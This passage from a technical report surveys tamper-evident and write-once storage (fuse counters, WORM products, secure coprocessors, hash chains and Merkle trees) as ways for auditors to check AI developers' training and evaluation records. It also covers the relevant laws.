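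Until a unary counter is closed, anyone with access can raise it but nobody can lower it. It therefore suits counts that a developer would prefer to be low, such as operations performed, training runs started or dangerous test results. It does not suit a count of safety tests passed, which the developer could raise at will. It also does not help if the developer never burns the fuse.

O'Gara and colleagues considered the same idea for AI chips in 2025. They want monotonic counters, which can go up but not down and which keep their value when the power is off. Such a counter could hold the total number of operations a chip has performed, or the number of licences its owner has activated. Burning fuses in sequence would guarantee that nobody could lower the count. They think burning fuses is probably practical only for counting infrequent events that are unlikely to reach a high total, such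 as licence activations.

A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations spread evenly over 100,000 chips comes to 10<sup>21</sup> operations per chip. On an array of about 4,000 fuses, like IBM's, each fuse would have to represent 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so some other memory would have to keep the running total between burns. O'Gara and colleagues suggest flash for totals that change quickly. Flash is slow to write and wears out, so the chip would save the total at intervals, perhaps hourly. A capacitor would supply enough power for a last save if the electricity failed, because otherwise an owner could keep operations out of the total by cutting the power just before each save. Since flash can be erased, the counter's security would depend on its controller and enclosure rather than on a physically irreversible change.

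Published designs for data-centre hardware already use fuse counters. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra is a security block built into larger chips, and its stated scope includes accelerators, the class that includes AI chips. One of its purposes is to stop an attacker from installing an old version of the chip's internal software that is validly signed but has a known flaw. The chip stores the lowest acceptable version number in fuses and rejects anything older.

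CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* requires these numbers to be stored so that each increment burns one more bit. A 32-bit field can therefore count only to 32. If the power fails during a burn, the number can't decrease, and the chip finishes the burn when it next starts. If a manufacturer raises the minimum by mistake, nobody can lower it again.

The same specification includes a fuse that turns the whole check off. Once it is burned, the chip accepts old versions and stops advancing the counters. CHIPS Alliance says manufacturers must never burn it on production devices and recommends extra checks to prevent that. This is another bit whose blank state matters to an auditor, because burning it irreversibly makes the chip ignore the counter, even if the counter itself cannot be reversed.

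Writing to a word a second time corrupts its error-correcting bits, so CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* rules out such bits for counters and recommends keeping three copies of each counter bit. The chip reads a 1 if any of the three copies is a 1, because a fuse bit is much more likely to stay stuck at 0 than to turn into a 1 by itself. With three copies of each bit, 32 physical bits can count only to 10.

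OpenTitan takes a different approach for the words that record a chip's stage of manufacture. According to *Hardware Interfaces*, its engineers chose the successive values so that each can overwrite the one before and still agree with the check bits. According to a source-code comment reproduced in *Line Coverage for Module*, these values also rule out invalid changes of stage even if someone tampers with the surrounding logic. Designers can therefore allow later writes if they decide in advance exactly which ones are legitimate.

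OpenTitan also counts attempts to change stage, successful or not, and allows 24 in total. Many of these changes require a secret code. When one does, the chip advances the counter before checking the code, so a wrong guess always uses up an attempt. The same order would be useful for evaluations. If the recorder burns a bit before a test starts, the developer can't wait for the result and then decide whether to record the test.

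### Fixing the format before the first write

In 1982 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir asked how many times one could reuse a write-once medium such as a punched card or an optical disc. They found that three cells can store two bits of data and later store two different bits, while using fresh cells each time would take four.

| Data | First writing | Second writing |
|---|---|---|
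| 00 | 000 | 111 |
| 01 | 001 | 110 |
| 10 | 010 | 101 |
| 11 | 100 | 011 |

Suppose the cells hold 001, which means 01. To change the data to 10, the user writes a 1 in the left cell, which gives 101. A reader uses the first column if at most one cell holds a 1, and the second column if two or three do. Any first value can be changed to any other this way without returning a cell to 0. If the data stay the same, the user writes nothing.

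This code saves discs but is poorly suited to evidence, because all eight patterns of three cells are valid and so none of them reveals tampering. The Manchester code deliberately uses extra space so that tampering shows up as an invalid pattern.

The result also shows why the verifier and the prover have to agree on a format before the first write. Three cells that read 101 mean the number 5 in ordinary binary, the number 2 if each written cell stands for one event, and the two bits 10 in Rivest and Shamir's code. A prover who could name the format afterwards could choose the most convenient meaning without changing a cell. They need to agree on how many times anyone may write to each cell, and where each entry and the closing entry go.

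Freedom in the layout creates a second problem, which concerned both groups working on votes. If a recorder can put a new entry in any of eight empty slots, a malicious recorder can use its choice of slot to pass on three bits of secret information, and the entry will look normal. In an election, those bits could reveal who voted for whom. In a data centre, a developer might worry that a recorder supplied by the verifier was leaking trade secrets this way. Moran and colleagues remove the choice by using a deterministic layout, which allows only one correct pattern for any given contents. A developer could recalculate that pattern and compare it with the chip bit by bit.

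They also wanted the pattern to be the same whatever order the ballots arrived in, to protect voters' privacy. In Molnar and colleagues' simple method, the module sorts all the entries alphabetically with each new entry, writes the sorted list in fresh space and wipes the old list. But the space required grows with the square of the number of entries. A thousand entries take 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 slots, or 500,500.

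Moran and colleagues spread the entries over a series of tables instead. Each entry goes into several predetermined slots of the first table. If too many entries land in one slot, the module permanently wipes that slot. If an entry loses all its slots, the module moves it to the next table. They choose the slots to guarantee that each table keeps a fair share of the entries, and the memory required grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries.

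Before the polls close, someone who can write to the chip may be able to turn the compact layout's pattern for one ballot into the valid pattern for a set of other ballots, deleting the first ballot without trace. Moran and colleagues proved that any deterministic layout that prevents this and also hides the order of entries needs memory that grows almost as fast as the square of the number of entries.

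Training records can largely avoid that overhead, because an auditor usually wants to know the order of events. If a recorder writes each entry in Manchester code in the next free slot, nobody can change or delete an entry without leaving spoiled pairs, even before the record is closed. Until it is closed, someone can still add false entries.

### Accidents and destruction

Both codes assume that bits change in only one direction, which is not strictly true of some of the media. A nichrome fuse that grows back turns a 0 into a 1. If one fuse regrows and someone melts another, the data 101 can become 110, which also contains a single 0, so the count still matches. The Manchester code is safer here, because the two changes go unnoticed only if they fall within the same pair.

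Power failures are a more common problem. Molnar and colleagues assume that each write finishes completely and in the right order, but note that real PROMs may not behave this way. The Manchester code gives an auditor some help in distinguishing an interrupted write from later tampering, because an interrupted write should leave blank pairs in the middle of an entry, while tampering leaves spoiled ones. With the shorter code, either event only produces a count that doesn't fit.

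The codes show damage but do not repair it. Moran and colleagues concede that an attacker who can write to their memory can flip every bit and erase the record. If somebody spoils only 20 of the 256 pairs that hold a hash, the auditor can still tell the developer's original file from a doctored one, because the chance that a different file matches all 236 remaining pairs is one in 2<sup>236</sup>. But a developer who wants to destroy the hash will spoil all 256 pairs, and the auditor will then know only that an entry existed.

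## Write-once by controller or software, and the rules that accept it

Most products sold as WORM store data on rewritable tapes, hard disks or flash chips, and a controller or program blocks commands to overwrite it. If an intruder can reach the data only through that controller, this may protect a record as well as a blown fuse would. It protects the record from the machine's owner only as long as nobody can change or bypass the controller.

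Businesses moved to this kind of storage because optical discs became impractical. *Content Immutable Storage* (Hsu, Huang and Ong, 2004), a paper from IBM's research division, explained that discs improved slowly while the volume of records grew fast, so companies ended up with huge collections in which nobody could find a record quickly. Vendors responded with magnetic disks and protective software, which the researchers thought gave too little protection against insiders. Optical storage has continued to decline. *The Reverse File System* (Guardiola Múzquiz, González-Gómez and Soriano-Salvador) reports that Sony launched a 5-terabyte optical product in 2020 and discontinued it in 2024.

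### Tape, disk arrays and cloud storage

A WORM tape cartridge in the common LTO format looks much like a rewritable one and has the same capacity. The ninth generation holds 18 terabytes before compression, enough for nine checkpoints of a trillion-weight model. According to IBM's *WORM functionality for LTO tape drives and media*, the factory writes a special format onto the tape, and a memory chip in the cartridge helps identify the cartridge as write-once. If the factory data on the tape and the chip do not match, IBM drives report an error.

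IBM's *Data security on WORM media* explains that the drive's firmware, its built-in software, tracks where new data may begin and rejects any change to the data before that point. A drive without WORM-capable firmware cannot write to the cartridge at all.

To remove the protection, someone would need a drive that ignores these marks. Sion and Winslett (2007), in *Towards Regulatory Compliance in Data Management*, point out that tape products rely on users having only approved drives. Few people could build or modify a drive to do this, but a state or a large company could probably hire them. Destroying the record takes much less skill, because a strong enough magnet will erase the tape.

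NetApp sells SnapLock, a widely used retention lock for its disk arrays, which are cabinets of drives behind a shared controller. NetApp's *Learn about ONTAP SnapLock* describes two modes. In Compliance mode, nobody can delete a locked file until its retention period ends. In Enterprise mode, a designated administrator can delete it early through a procedure recorded in an audit log. NetApp's *SnapLock feature in ONTAP 9* adds that an administrator with full privileges can also destroy Enterprise data before the period ends. Dell's *OneFS 7.0 and later* describes a strict mode similar to Compliance mode, in which even the account that manages compliance cannot delete locked files.

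These locks expire according to a clock, so an administrator who could set it forward ten years could end every ten-year lock immediately. NetApp therefore uses a special clock that the administrator can set only once. After that, the clock counts the hardware's ticks, and nobody can move it forward.

Enterprise mode also allows an array to move some of its data to a cloud provider to save space, and NetApp warns that a cloud administrator can then delete that data. An auditor who checks only the array's settings could miss this.

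Cloud providers also offer locks. *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud division, protects files, which it calls objects. In governance mode, users with a particular permission can remove the lock. In compliance mode, nobody in the customer's organisation can remove it, including the root user, who controls the whole account. The customer can then delete the object early only by closing the account.

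The lock applies to one version of a file, not its name, so a revision can hide the original, as on some write-once discs. A developer that has locked a file containing a 2 can later upload a file with the same name containing a 1, and anyone who asks for the file by name will get the 1. To find the original, the auditor has to ask for the list of versions.

The cloud provider's engineers still control the software and hardware behind the lock. Renting storage from an independent provider is useful because a forger then needs help from a second company. This protection is much weaker when the developer runs its own cloud, as Google does.

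In all of these products, the customer also chooses how long the lock lasts. The default minimum on a NetApp volume is zero years. A verifier who wants ten years of records has to check the retention period as well as the mode.

Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues built a cheaper device, Socarrat, that enforces the write-once rule outside the main computer. It is a single-board computer, such as a Raspberry Pi, with a disk attached, and the parts cost about €100. It looks like an ordinary USB drive to the server. It works out from the incoming blocks of data which file the server is trying to change, accepts additions to the end of the log and discards everything else. An intruder with full control of the server therefore cannot rewrite the log with ordinary disk commands. An auditor sets the device up beforehand and later checks the log with a separate verification tool. Socarrat resembles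 the small vote-recording module that Molnar and colleagues proposed, but uses rewritable storage instead of a PROM.

### Insiders with physical access

*WORM-SEAL* (Li, Ma and Li, 2009) describes the attack these products are least able to stop. An executive learns that an investigation is coming and asks a system administrator to change or hide an incriminating record. The administrator has the passwords, access to the machine room and perhaps a generous budget.

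Sion (2010) argues in a patent application, *Method And Apparatus For Tamper-proof Wirte-once-read-many Computer Storage*, that such an insider can bypass the controller by replacing the disk behind it with an identical unit that holds an altered copy. Checksums don't reveal the exchange if their keys are in the same machine, because the insider can use them to compute new checksums. A stronger enclosure helps only partly, because disks fail regularly and the people who open the enclosure to replace them are the ones the auditor is worried about.

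Sion and Winslett conclude that WORM storage is impossible without tamper-proof hardware that takes an active part in each write. This is too strong for all media, since a blown fuse stays blown without a processor. It is more convincing for rewritable disks held by their owner, because the disk itself doesn't record that it was changed.

Even if nobody can alter the stored records, someone can tamper with the index or with the data on its way to the auditor. Hsu and Ong (2004), in *Fossilization*, consider an archive whose records nobody can alter but whose index anyone can edit. If someone removes a record's entry from the index, no search will find the record. Someone could also install a program between the archive and the auditor that changes a 2 to a 1. Hsu and Ong therefore judge that WORM storage "by itself effectively offers no value as far as trust is concerned". An auditor can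 avoid some of this tampering by reading the medium with independent equipment and comparing the files with hashes from another source.

Hsu and Ong assumed that records are true when somebody first writes them. They argued that people rarely know in advance which record they will later want to change, and that periodic audits keep people honest when they create records. Sion and Winslett were less comfortable with this assumption and remarked that a malicious owner would not log suspicious emails.

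The assumption is even weaker for AI training. A developer knows as soon as a test ends that two dangerous results are unwelcome. If a law applies above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the developer knows before the run starts that it would prefer not to record a total above that.

### A coprocessor that signs every record

*Strong WORM* (Sion, 2008) proposed a remedy that leaves the data on ordinary disks and adds a secure coprocessor to the server. The coprocessor is a small computer in a sealed enclosure, and it destroys its secret keys if someone tries to open the enclosure. The patent application explains how the server and coprocessor work together.

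1. The server writes a new record to disk and notifies the coprocessor, which assigns it the next serial number.
2. The coprocessor signs two statements. One ties the serial number to the retention period and similar details, and the other ties it to a hash of the record.
3. The server stores both signatures on the ordinary disk.
4. Every few minutes, the coprocessor signs the highest serial number it has issued so far, together with the time.

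An auditor can check all this with the coprocessor's public key, which a regulator or another outside authority has certified. If someone has altered a record, its signature no longer matches. If someone has removed one from the middle, a serial number is missing. If the owner drops the last fifty records, the highest remaining number is lower than the highest one the coprocessor signed.

The coprocessor does not stop anyone from wiping the disk, so Strong WORM is tamper-evident storage, despite its name. The owner could also destroy the coprocessor. Existing signatures would remain valid, but nothing could sign an up-to-date highest number, so the auditor would see that the record had stopped.

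*Strong WORM* reports in its abstract that one coprocessor can support over 2,500 transactions a second, and the later journal version, *Fighting mallory the insider* (2012), gives the same figure for writes. According to the patent application, the system can reach 2,000 to 2,500 writes a second only in bursts of one to three hours, and its sustained rate is 450 to 500.

The IBM coprocessor that Sion used ran at 266 megahertz, while the server's main processor ran at 3.4 gigahertz, because the coprocessor's sealed enclosure traps heat. To keep up during a burst, the coprocessor signs with short 512-bit keys, which are quick to use but easier to break, and signs again with longer keys when the load falls. It also accepts the server's own hash of each record and checks it afterwards. Sion assumed that a short key would withstand an attack for one to three hours at most, so the coprocessor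 must replace the short-key signatures within that time. By 2015 other researchers could break such a key in about four hours with $75 worth of rented computing. Computing has become much cheaper since, so a modern version would probably need longer keys throughout and faster hardware to handle them.

Even at the sustained rate, one coprocessor could handle records from many chips. If each of 100,000 chips in a data centre reported its activity once an hour, the coprocessor would receive about 28 records a second. If they reported every minute, the rate would be nearly 1,700 a second, which would take four coprocessors if capacity grows in proportion to their number, as Sion expects.

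WORM-SEAL, a design by Li and colleagues, requires even less work from the secure hardware. The coprocessor keeps a single hash that represents the whole archive and updates it at regular intervals, whereas in Strong WORM it signs every record. The server combines all the changes since the last update into one 128-byte value and sends it to the coprocessor, which processes it in about 0.12 milliseconds. The size and processing time stayed the same in tests with up to a million changed pages in one interval. With a conventional hash tree, the coprocessor's work grew almost in proportion to the number of changes.

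The server does the extra work instead. The special hash function that makes this possible takes about a millisecond, several hundred times as long as the ordinary one in the same tests. Li and colleagues consider the slowdown acceptable because reading from the disks takes most of the time. A single secure device could then serve many archives, even over a long-distance network, so it would not have to be in the prover's building.

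WORM-SEAL also requires the server to prove that a search has returned every matching record in the archive, for example when an auditor asks for every evaluation result for one model. The proof does not cover results that the developer never entered. The security guarantee covers only data that the server committed before an attacker took control of the server. When the prover is the adversary, it controls the server from the first day. The design still prevents the prover from changing its records unnoticed, but those records may have been false when it entered them.

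### The broker-dealer rule

Finance has the longest experience with mandatory WORM storage. Rule 17a-4(f) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves, keep electronic records. The SEC (1997) first allowed electronic storage so that firms could save time and money while preserving the integrity of their records. Its main condition was that firms use a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format.

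Many people thought the SEC's requirement for "non-erasable" storage meant optical discs (Baltazar, 2003, *WORM Systems Aid Compliance*). In May 2003 the SEC clarified that the rule set a standard without prescribing a technology. A broker could use rewritable disks if "integrated hardware and software control codes" prevented anyone from overwriting or erasing a record during its retention period. Systems that only reduced the risk of overwriting, for example by requiring a password, did not qualify. NetApp still stresses that SnapLock combines hardware and software, because it reads the rule as requiring both. So for most of the rule's history, storage could count as "non-erasable" even if erasing the data was physically possible, as long as the system did not permit it.

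On October 12, 2022, the SEC made WORM optional. SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) describes the alternative, an audit trail from which an examiner can re-create any changed or deleted record. The trail must include every change and deletion, the date and time of each action, the identity of the person responsible where applicable, and anything else needed to show that the record is authentic. A firm may change a 2 to a 1, for example, if its system keeps the 2 and shows who changed it and when. Firms had to comply by May 3, 2023.

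In its announcement, the SEC said the audit-trail alternative would give firms more flexibility and match current practice more closely, while still protecting the original records. Many firms could now meet the rule with the systems they already used for daily business. According to the law firm Troutman, SEC chair Gary Gensler said firms with audit-trail technology need no longer feel obliged to keep separate WORM records. The SEC kept the WORM option for firms that wanted to continue using it.

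The amendments also cover access to the records, which a storage medium cannot guarantee. A senior executive or an outside party must promise in writing to provide the records to regulators, and the broker must hand them over in a reasonably usable electronic format. A cloud company that stores the records can promise in writing not to obstruct an examination, but only if the broker can reach the records without the company's help.

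The SEC decided in 2022 that brokers can do without write-once storage, but brokers are unusually easy to check. A trade also appears in the records of the customer, the other party and often an exchange, so a broker that alters its own copy risks contradicting those records. An internal training run may leave no detailed record outside the developer's premises, so the SEC's decision doesn't show that write-once storage is unnecessary for AI developers.

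An audit trail also needs protection, because an administrator who can edit both the record and the trail can change the record and then remove the evidence. The amended rule requires the trail to be complete but leaves the firm to work out how to keep it that way. One cheap method, which combines the rule's two options, would be to keep the trail on ordinary disks and write a hash of it to write-once media each day.

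### What AI laws require developers to keep

No major law on frontier AI requires write-once storage or specifies a storage medium for the records it covers. Four texts matter most. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those provisions since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

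| Text | What the developer must record or keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation of the model, including how the developer trained and tested it, the computing power used and the evaluation results | The developer keeps it up to date; the EU representative of a foreign developer keeps a copy for 10 years after release |
| EU code of practice | Earlier versions of that documentation, with further detail on evaluations and safety measures for the most capable models | 10 years after release |
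| EU code of practice, serious incidents | The information gathered about each incident | At least 5 years |
| California SB 53 | The full text of anything the developer blacks out in the safety documents it must publish | 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | The safety protocol and its revisions, and tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests | As long as the model is in use, plus 5 years |

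The original text of New York's bill came closest to requiring evidence that an auditor could check independently. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended version largely follows California's wording and seems to drop the duty to keep repeatable test records.

The remaining duty is mostly to keep documents about a training run, not the run's own logs. For instance, the AI Act requires a figure for the computing power used, but a developer can report a total number of operations without preserving the measurements behind it. The Act also requires high-risk AI systems, such as some that screen job applicants, to log events automatically, and the companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Those provisions, which the EU has moved to postpone, cover what a system does in use,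 not how its developer trained the underlying model.

The code of practice comes closest to a rule about storage. Developers who sign it agree to check the quality and integrity of their documentation, keep it as evidence of compliance and protect it from "unintended alterations". An ordinary backup system can provide that protection. The wording does not obviously cover deliberate changes by the developer.

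These laws rely on penalties to keep developers honest. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include supplying misleading information. California can impose up to $1 million in penalties per violation, and its law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Such penalties deter a developer only if somebody can discover that a record is false, which is harder when the developer can rewrite its records privately.

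Some duties to publish or report also prevent a developer from quietly replacing a document once others have it. SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

These laws do not prevent a developer from using write-once media voluntarily, or a regulator from asking for them later. Technical standards do not prevent this either. BSI's *Document management trustworthy storage system (TSS) functional and technical requirements* requires stored information to be immutable and authentic but deliberately leaves the choice of medium open.

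### Permanent records and the duty to delete

Write-once storage can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and gives people the right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Training records can contain a lot of personal data, including web pages in the dataset, users' conversations with a model, and the names of the employees who ran each test. The kind of audit trail the SEC describes has to identify people, because its purpose is to show who changed what.

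The right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation needs for a legal claim or that EU or member-state law obliges it to process. The second exception may not cover the ten-year periods in the code of practice, because signing the code is voluntary, and it doesn't cover a duty that exists only under Californian law. Even when an exception applies, the developer has to be able to delete the data once the reason for keeping it has gone.

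A retention lock has an advantage over a fuse or a disc when data must eventually be deleted, because the lock expires. Destroying a disc also deletes the data, but it destroys other people's records on it too. Under the SEC's 2003 guidance, a broker's storage has to be non-erasable only for as long as the broker must keep the record.

The usual answer is to keep personal data off the permanent medium and store only hashes there. The files stay on ordinary disks, where the developer can delete them. A plain hash is not always enough, because anyone could recover a phone number from its hash by trying all ten billion ten-digit numbers, which takes one graphics card seconds. The developer therefore has to add a long random number to the data before hashing, as in the commitments described earlier, and destroy that number along with the file.

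The developer also has to decide in advance how much each hash covers. If one hash covers a file with a million people's conversations, deleting one conversation changes the file, and the hash no longer matches it. With a separate hash for each conversation, the developer can delete one and still prove that the others are unchanged.

Another method is to encrypt each record with its own key, write the encrypted version to the permanent medium and keep the key on erasable storage. Destroying every copy of the key makes the record unreadable. NetApp warns that if the key to an encrypted volume is lost, the locked files on it may be irretrievable. Unlike a hash with a random number, encryption leaves the whole record on the disc, so an overlooked copy of the key or a future method of breaking the cipher could expose it.

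It is not entirely settled whether either method legally counts as erasure. In 2018 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, concluded that deleting the key or the original data behind a blockchain record brings an organisation closer to the effects of erasure, but it did not say that the two are always equivalent. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal data for an organisation that can trace them to a person, but not necessarily for a recipient that cannot. A hash might therefore count as personal data for the developer while it still has the original file, but not for an auditor who has only the hash.

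For an auditor, the more serious problem is that deletion gives a dishonest developer an excuse. The developer could destroy the encryption key to an embarrassing evaluation and say that a user had asked for erasure. The auditor would find an intact hash or an unreadable record and could not tell whether this was true.

Strong WORM offers a partial solution. When a record's retention period ends, the coprocessor deletes the record and signs a statement confirming the deletion, though an authorised regulator can block the deletion if a court needs the record. An auditor who finds a serial number with no record and no signed statement knows that someone removed the record improperly. Requests for early erasure would need a further safeguard, such as a rule that the developer must tell the verifier before it destroys a key. Separating personal data from results would also remove much of the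 excuse for deleting results, because a score stored in a file that contains only the character 2 is not personal data, and no user could demand its deletion.

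## Fixing a large log with a few permanent hashes

A chip's one-time-programmable memory can easily hold a test score, but not the log of a training run. Even the logs of a university department's servers are too large. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) collected 106 hours of logs from thirteen such servers and replayed them twenty times, producing 80 million events that took up 14 gigabytes. Storing those events would take about 1.7 million RP2350 chips, at 8 kilobytes per chip.

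A SHA-256 hash of the same log is 32 bytes. The developer can keep the log on ordinary disks and burn only the hash into the chip. An auditor can later hash the log and compare the result with the hash on the chip. Engineers call a hash used this way an anchor. Hashing the whole log as a single file would be clumsy, though, because the log keeps growing and an auditor would have to fetch all 14 gigabytes to check one entry.

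### A chain of three entries

Suppose a developer tests a model on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and logs 0, 2 and 1 dangerous results. A hash chain combines each new entry with the hash of everything before it. With H for the hash function and a row of zeros as the starting value, the logging program computes:

- C<sub>1</sub> = H(zeros, Monday's entry)
- C<sub>2</sub> = H(C<sub>1</sub>, Tuesday's entry)
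- C<sub>3</sub> = H(C<sub>2</sub>, Wednesday's entry)

On Wednesday evening the developer burns C<sub>3</sub> into the fuses. Months later, it changes Tuesday's 2 to a 1. The auditor recomputes the chain from the start. C<sub>1</sub> comes out as before, but C<sub>2</sub> is different, so C<sub>3</sub> no longer matches the fuses. The auditor can't tell from the mismatch which entry changed. If the developer had also burned C<sub>1</sub>, the auditor would at least know that Monday's entry was intact.

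*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that nobody can hide such a change without breaking the hash function. Suppose two different logs of the same length end in the same chain hash. Tracing both chains back from the end must lead to a step where the inputs differ but the hashes are the same, and finding such a pair of inputs is infeasible.

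Chains are slow to check because an auditor comparing Monday's entry with C<sub>3</sub> also needs every later entry, or at least the hash of each one. For a randomly chosen entry in the 80-million-event log, Crosby and Wallach put this at 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

### A tree of four entries

A Merkle tree needs far less. Suppose the developer tests the model again on Thursday and finds no dangerous results. The program hashes each of the four entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs until one is left, the Merkle root. The table shows what happens if the developer later changes Tuesday's entry.

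| Hash | Computed from | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| h<sub>1</sub> | Monday's entry | Same |
| h<sub>2</sub> | Tuesday's entry | Different |
| h<sub>3</sub> | Wednesday's entry | Same |
| h<sub>4</sub> | Thursday's entry | Same |
| h<sub>12</sub> | h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> | Different |
| h<sub>34</sub> | h<sub>3</sub> and h<sub>4</sub> | Same |
| Root | h<sub>12</sub> and h<sub>34</sub> | Different |

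transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* uses the same layout to show how one altered record changes every hash above it. To check Tuesday's entry alone, the auditor asks for that entry, h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>34</sub>. Hashing the entry gives h<sub>2</sub>, combining that with h<sub>1</sub> gives h<sub>12</sub>, and combining that with h<sub>34</sub> gives the root, which should match the one in the fuses.

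Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this proof, so 80 million entries need about 27. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, which attaches extra labels to each hash, the proof averaged 3,100 bytes. The prototype also puts a 0 in front of every entry before hashing it, and a 1 in front of every pair of hashes. Without these markers, a developer could join h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> and pass off the result as a single entry, since its hash is in the tree.

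### Linked time-stamps

Hash chains became well known as a way to date documents. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose pages are numbered and sewn in, which makes it hard to add or remove a page unnoticed.

In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, a customer sends the hash of a document to a time-stamping service. The service returns a signed certificate with the hash, the time, a serial number and details copied from the previous customer's certificate. When the next request comes in, the service also tells the first customer the identity of the next one. To back-date a document, the service would have to work its hash into certificates that other customers already hold. A sceptic can check by asking the next customer for their certificate, then the one after that. According to Haber and Stornetta, the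 only attack left is to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta combined many time-stamp requests in a Merkle tree and suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. The company Surety has used linked time-stamps since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with that day's hash in the *New York Times*.

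These schemes rely on outsiders who hold copies and, by design, not on any storage medium. A fuse array in the developer's own building relies on the medium, with no outsiders holding copies. It fixes what the log contained but doesn't show when the log was written. At a tenth of a millisecond per bit, 370 hashes could be written to an RP2350 in about ten seconds, so a developer with a blank chip could produce a whole year of log entries in an afternoon.

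Bayer and colleagues explain how to establish when an entry was written. To show that it was written no earlier than a certain day, the developer includes something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices. To show that it was written no later, the developer needs an outsider to see its hash at the time, because the fuses alone can't prove this.

A burned hash may also last longer than the function that produced it stays secure. Crosby and Wallach used SHA-1, for which other researchers published a collision in 2017. A developer can address this by making a new hash with a stronger function before the old function is broken. Haber and Stornetta first proposed renewing only the old certificate, but corrected this the following year. Once someone can find two documents with the same old hash, the certificate fits both, so the new hash has to cover the document as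 well as the certificate. Developers need to leave some fuses blank if they want to be able to burn a new hash later.

### Keys that change after every entry

Another line of research considers an uncompromised machine that an intruder may later take over. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the goal, which they called forward integrity. An intruder who breaks in at noon can write anything from then on, but must not be able to alter the morning's entries undetected.

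Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, achieved this with a secret key that keeps changing.

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key.
2. For each entry, the logging machine extends a hash chain and uses the current key to compute a tag for the chain's latest hash.
3. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one.

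An intruder who breaks in at entry 1,001 finds only the key for that entry. Reversing a hash function is infeasible, so the intruder cannot work out earlier keys or forge earlier tags. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recompute every tag.

The intruder can still delete the log. The trusted machine will detect the deletion at the next contact, but Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that cryptography cannot prevent it. To prevent deletion, they recommend hardware such as a WORM disc or a paper printout.

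The method offers little protection against a prover that owns the machine, because the prover can copy the starting key before the machine erases it. It can then rewrite the log from the first entry and give every false entry a correct tag. A burned hash doesn't have this weakness, because it contains no secret for the owner to copy.

### Proving that one log extends another

Crosby and Wallach assumed that the party keeping the log is dishonest from the start, which is the right assumption to make about a prover. Their history tree is a growing Merkle tree. The logger can publish a new root after each entry, and an auditor with two roots can demand proof that the later log still contains everything in the earlier one.

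Suppose Monday's root covers three entries and Tuesday's covers seven, in a tree with room for eight. The developer sends the auditor five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one for entry 3, one for entry 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. Combining the first two hashes, with the remaining places treated as empty, should give Monday's root, and combining all five should give Tuesday's. If both match, the auditor knows that the first three entries are the same in both logs without having read them.

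In the prototype, such a proof took 1,200 to 2,500 bytes for roots that were between two and two million events apart. With a hash chain, the auditor would need every event in between.

This makes a series of burned roots much more useful. A developer that dislikes Tuesday's results might go back to Monday's log and continue it differently, but if it has already burned Tuesday's root, no proof can connect that root to Wednesday's. The auditor has to ask for the proof, however. Crosby and Wallach stress that a logger can tamper with the entries a root covers if it knows nobody will check that root. Checking a random selection of roots is enough to make regular tampering very risky.

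A branch's hash never changes once every place in the branch is full, so the logger can write the tree to write-once storage in a fixed order, alongside the log. In the 80-million-event test, the tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, almost as much as the log.

The tree can also carry labels. If the logger marks each evaluation result and every branch that contains one, it can return all the results with a proof that it has left none out. The developer can also use the labels to delete routine data and prove that it deleted nothing else. In one test on four million events, Crosby and Wallach kept only those from one server, which removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree. For a training log, this works only if each entry has the right label from the start, because an unlabelled evaluation result would be deleted along with routine data such as temperature readings.

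### Lost entries and crashes

A hash protects only the log entries used to compute it. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) tested how many entries are lost when several programs log the activity of a 36-core machine running seven demanding workloads.

QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger, lost between 31% and 98% of its entries, depending on the workload. eAudit, a fast logger without cryptographic protection, lost at most 5%. Adding such protection raised its losses to between 10% and 52%. Nitro, built by the researchers who made that change to eAudit, lost at most 2.2%.

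Nitro tags each entry in the operating system's kernel as soon as the event happens, leaving an intruder almost no time to interfere. It keeps up with the rate of events by giving each processor core its own key and by shrinking the entries. In one workload the average entry took 24 bytes, compared with 850 in the standard Linux log. Nitro also encrypts the tags it stores. In an earlier design that stored them unencrypted, an intruder could cut off the end of the log and restore an old tag that matched the remaining entries.

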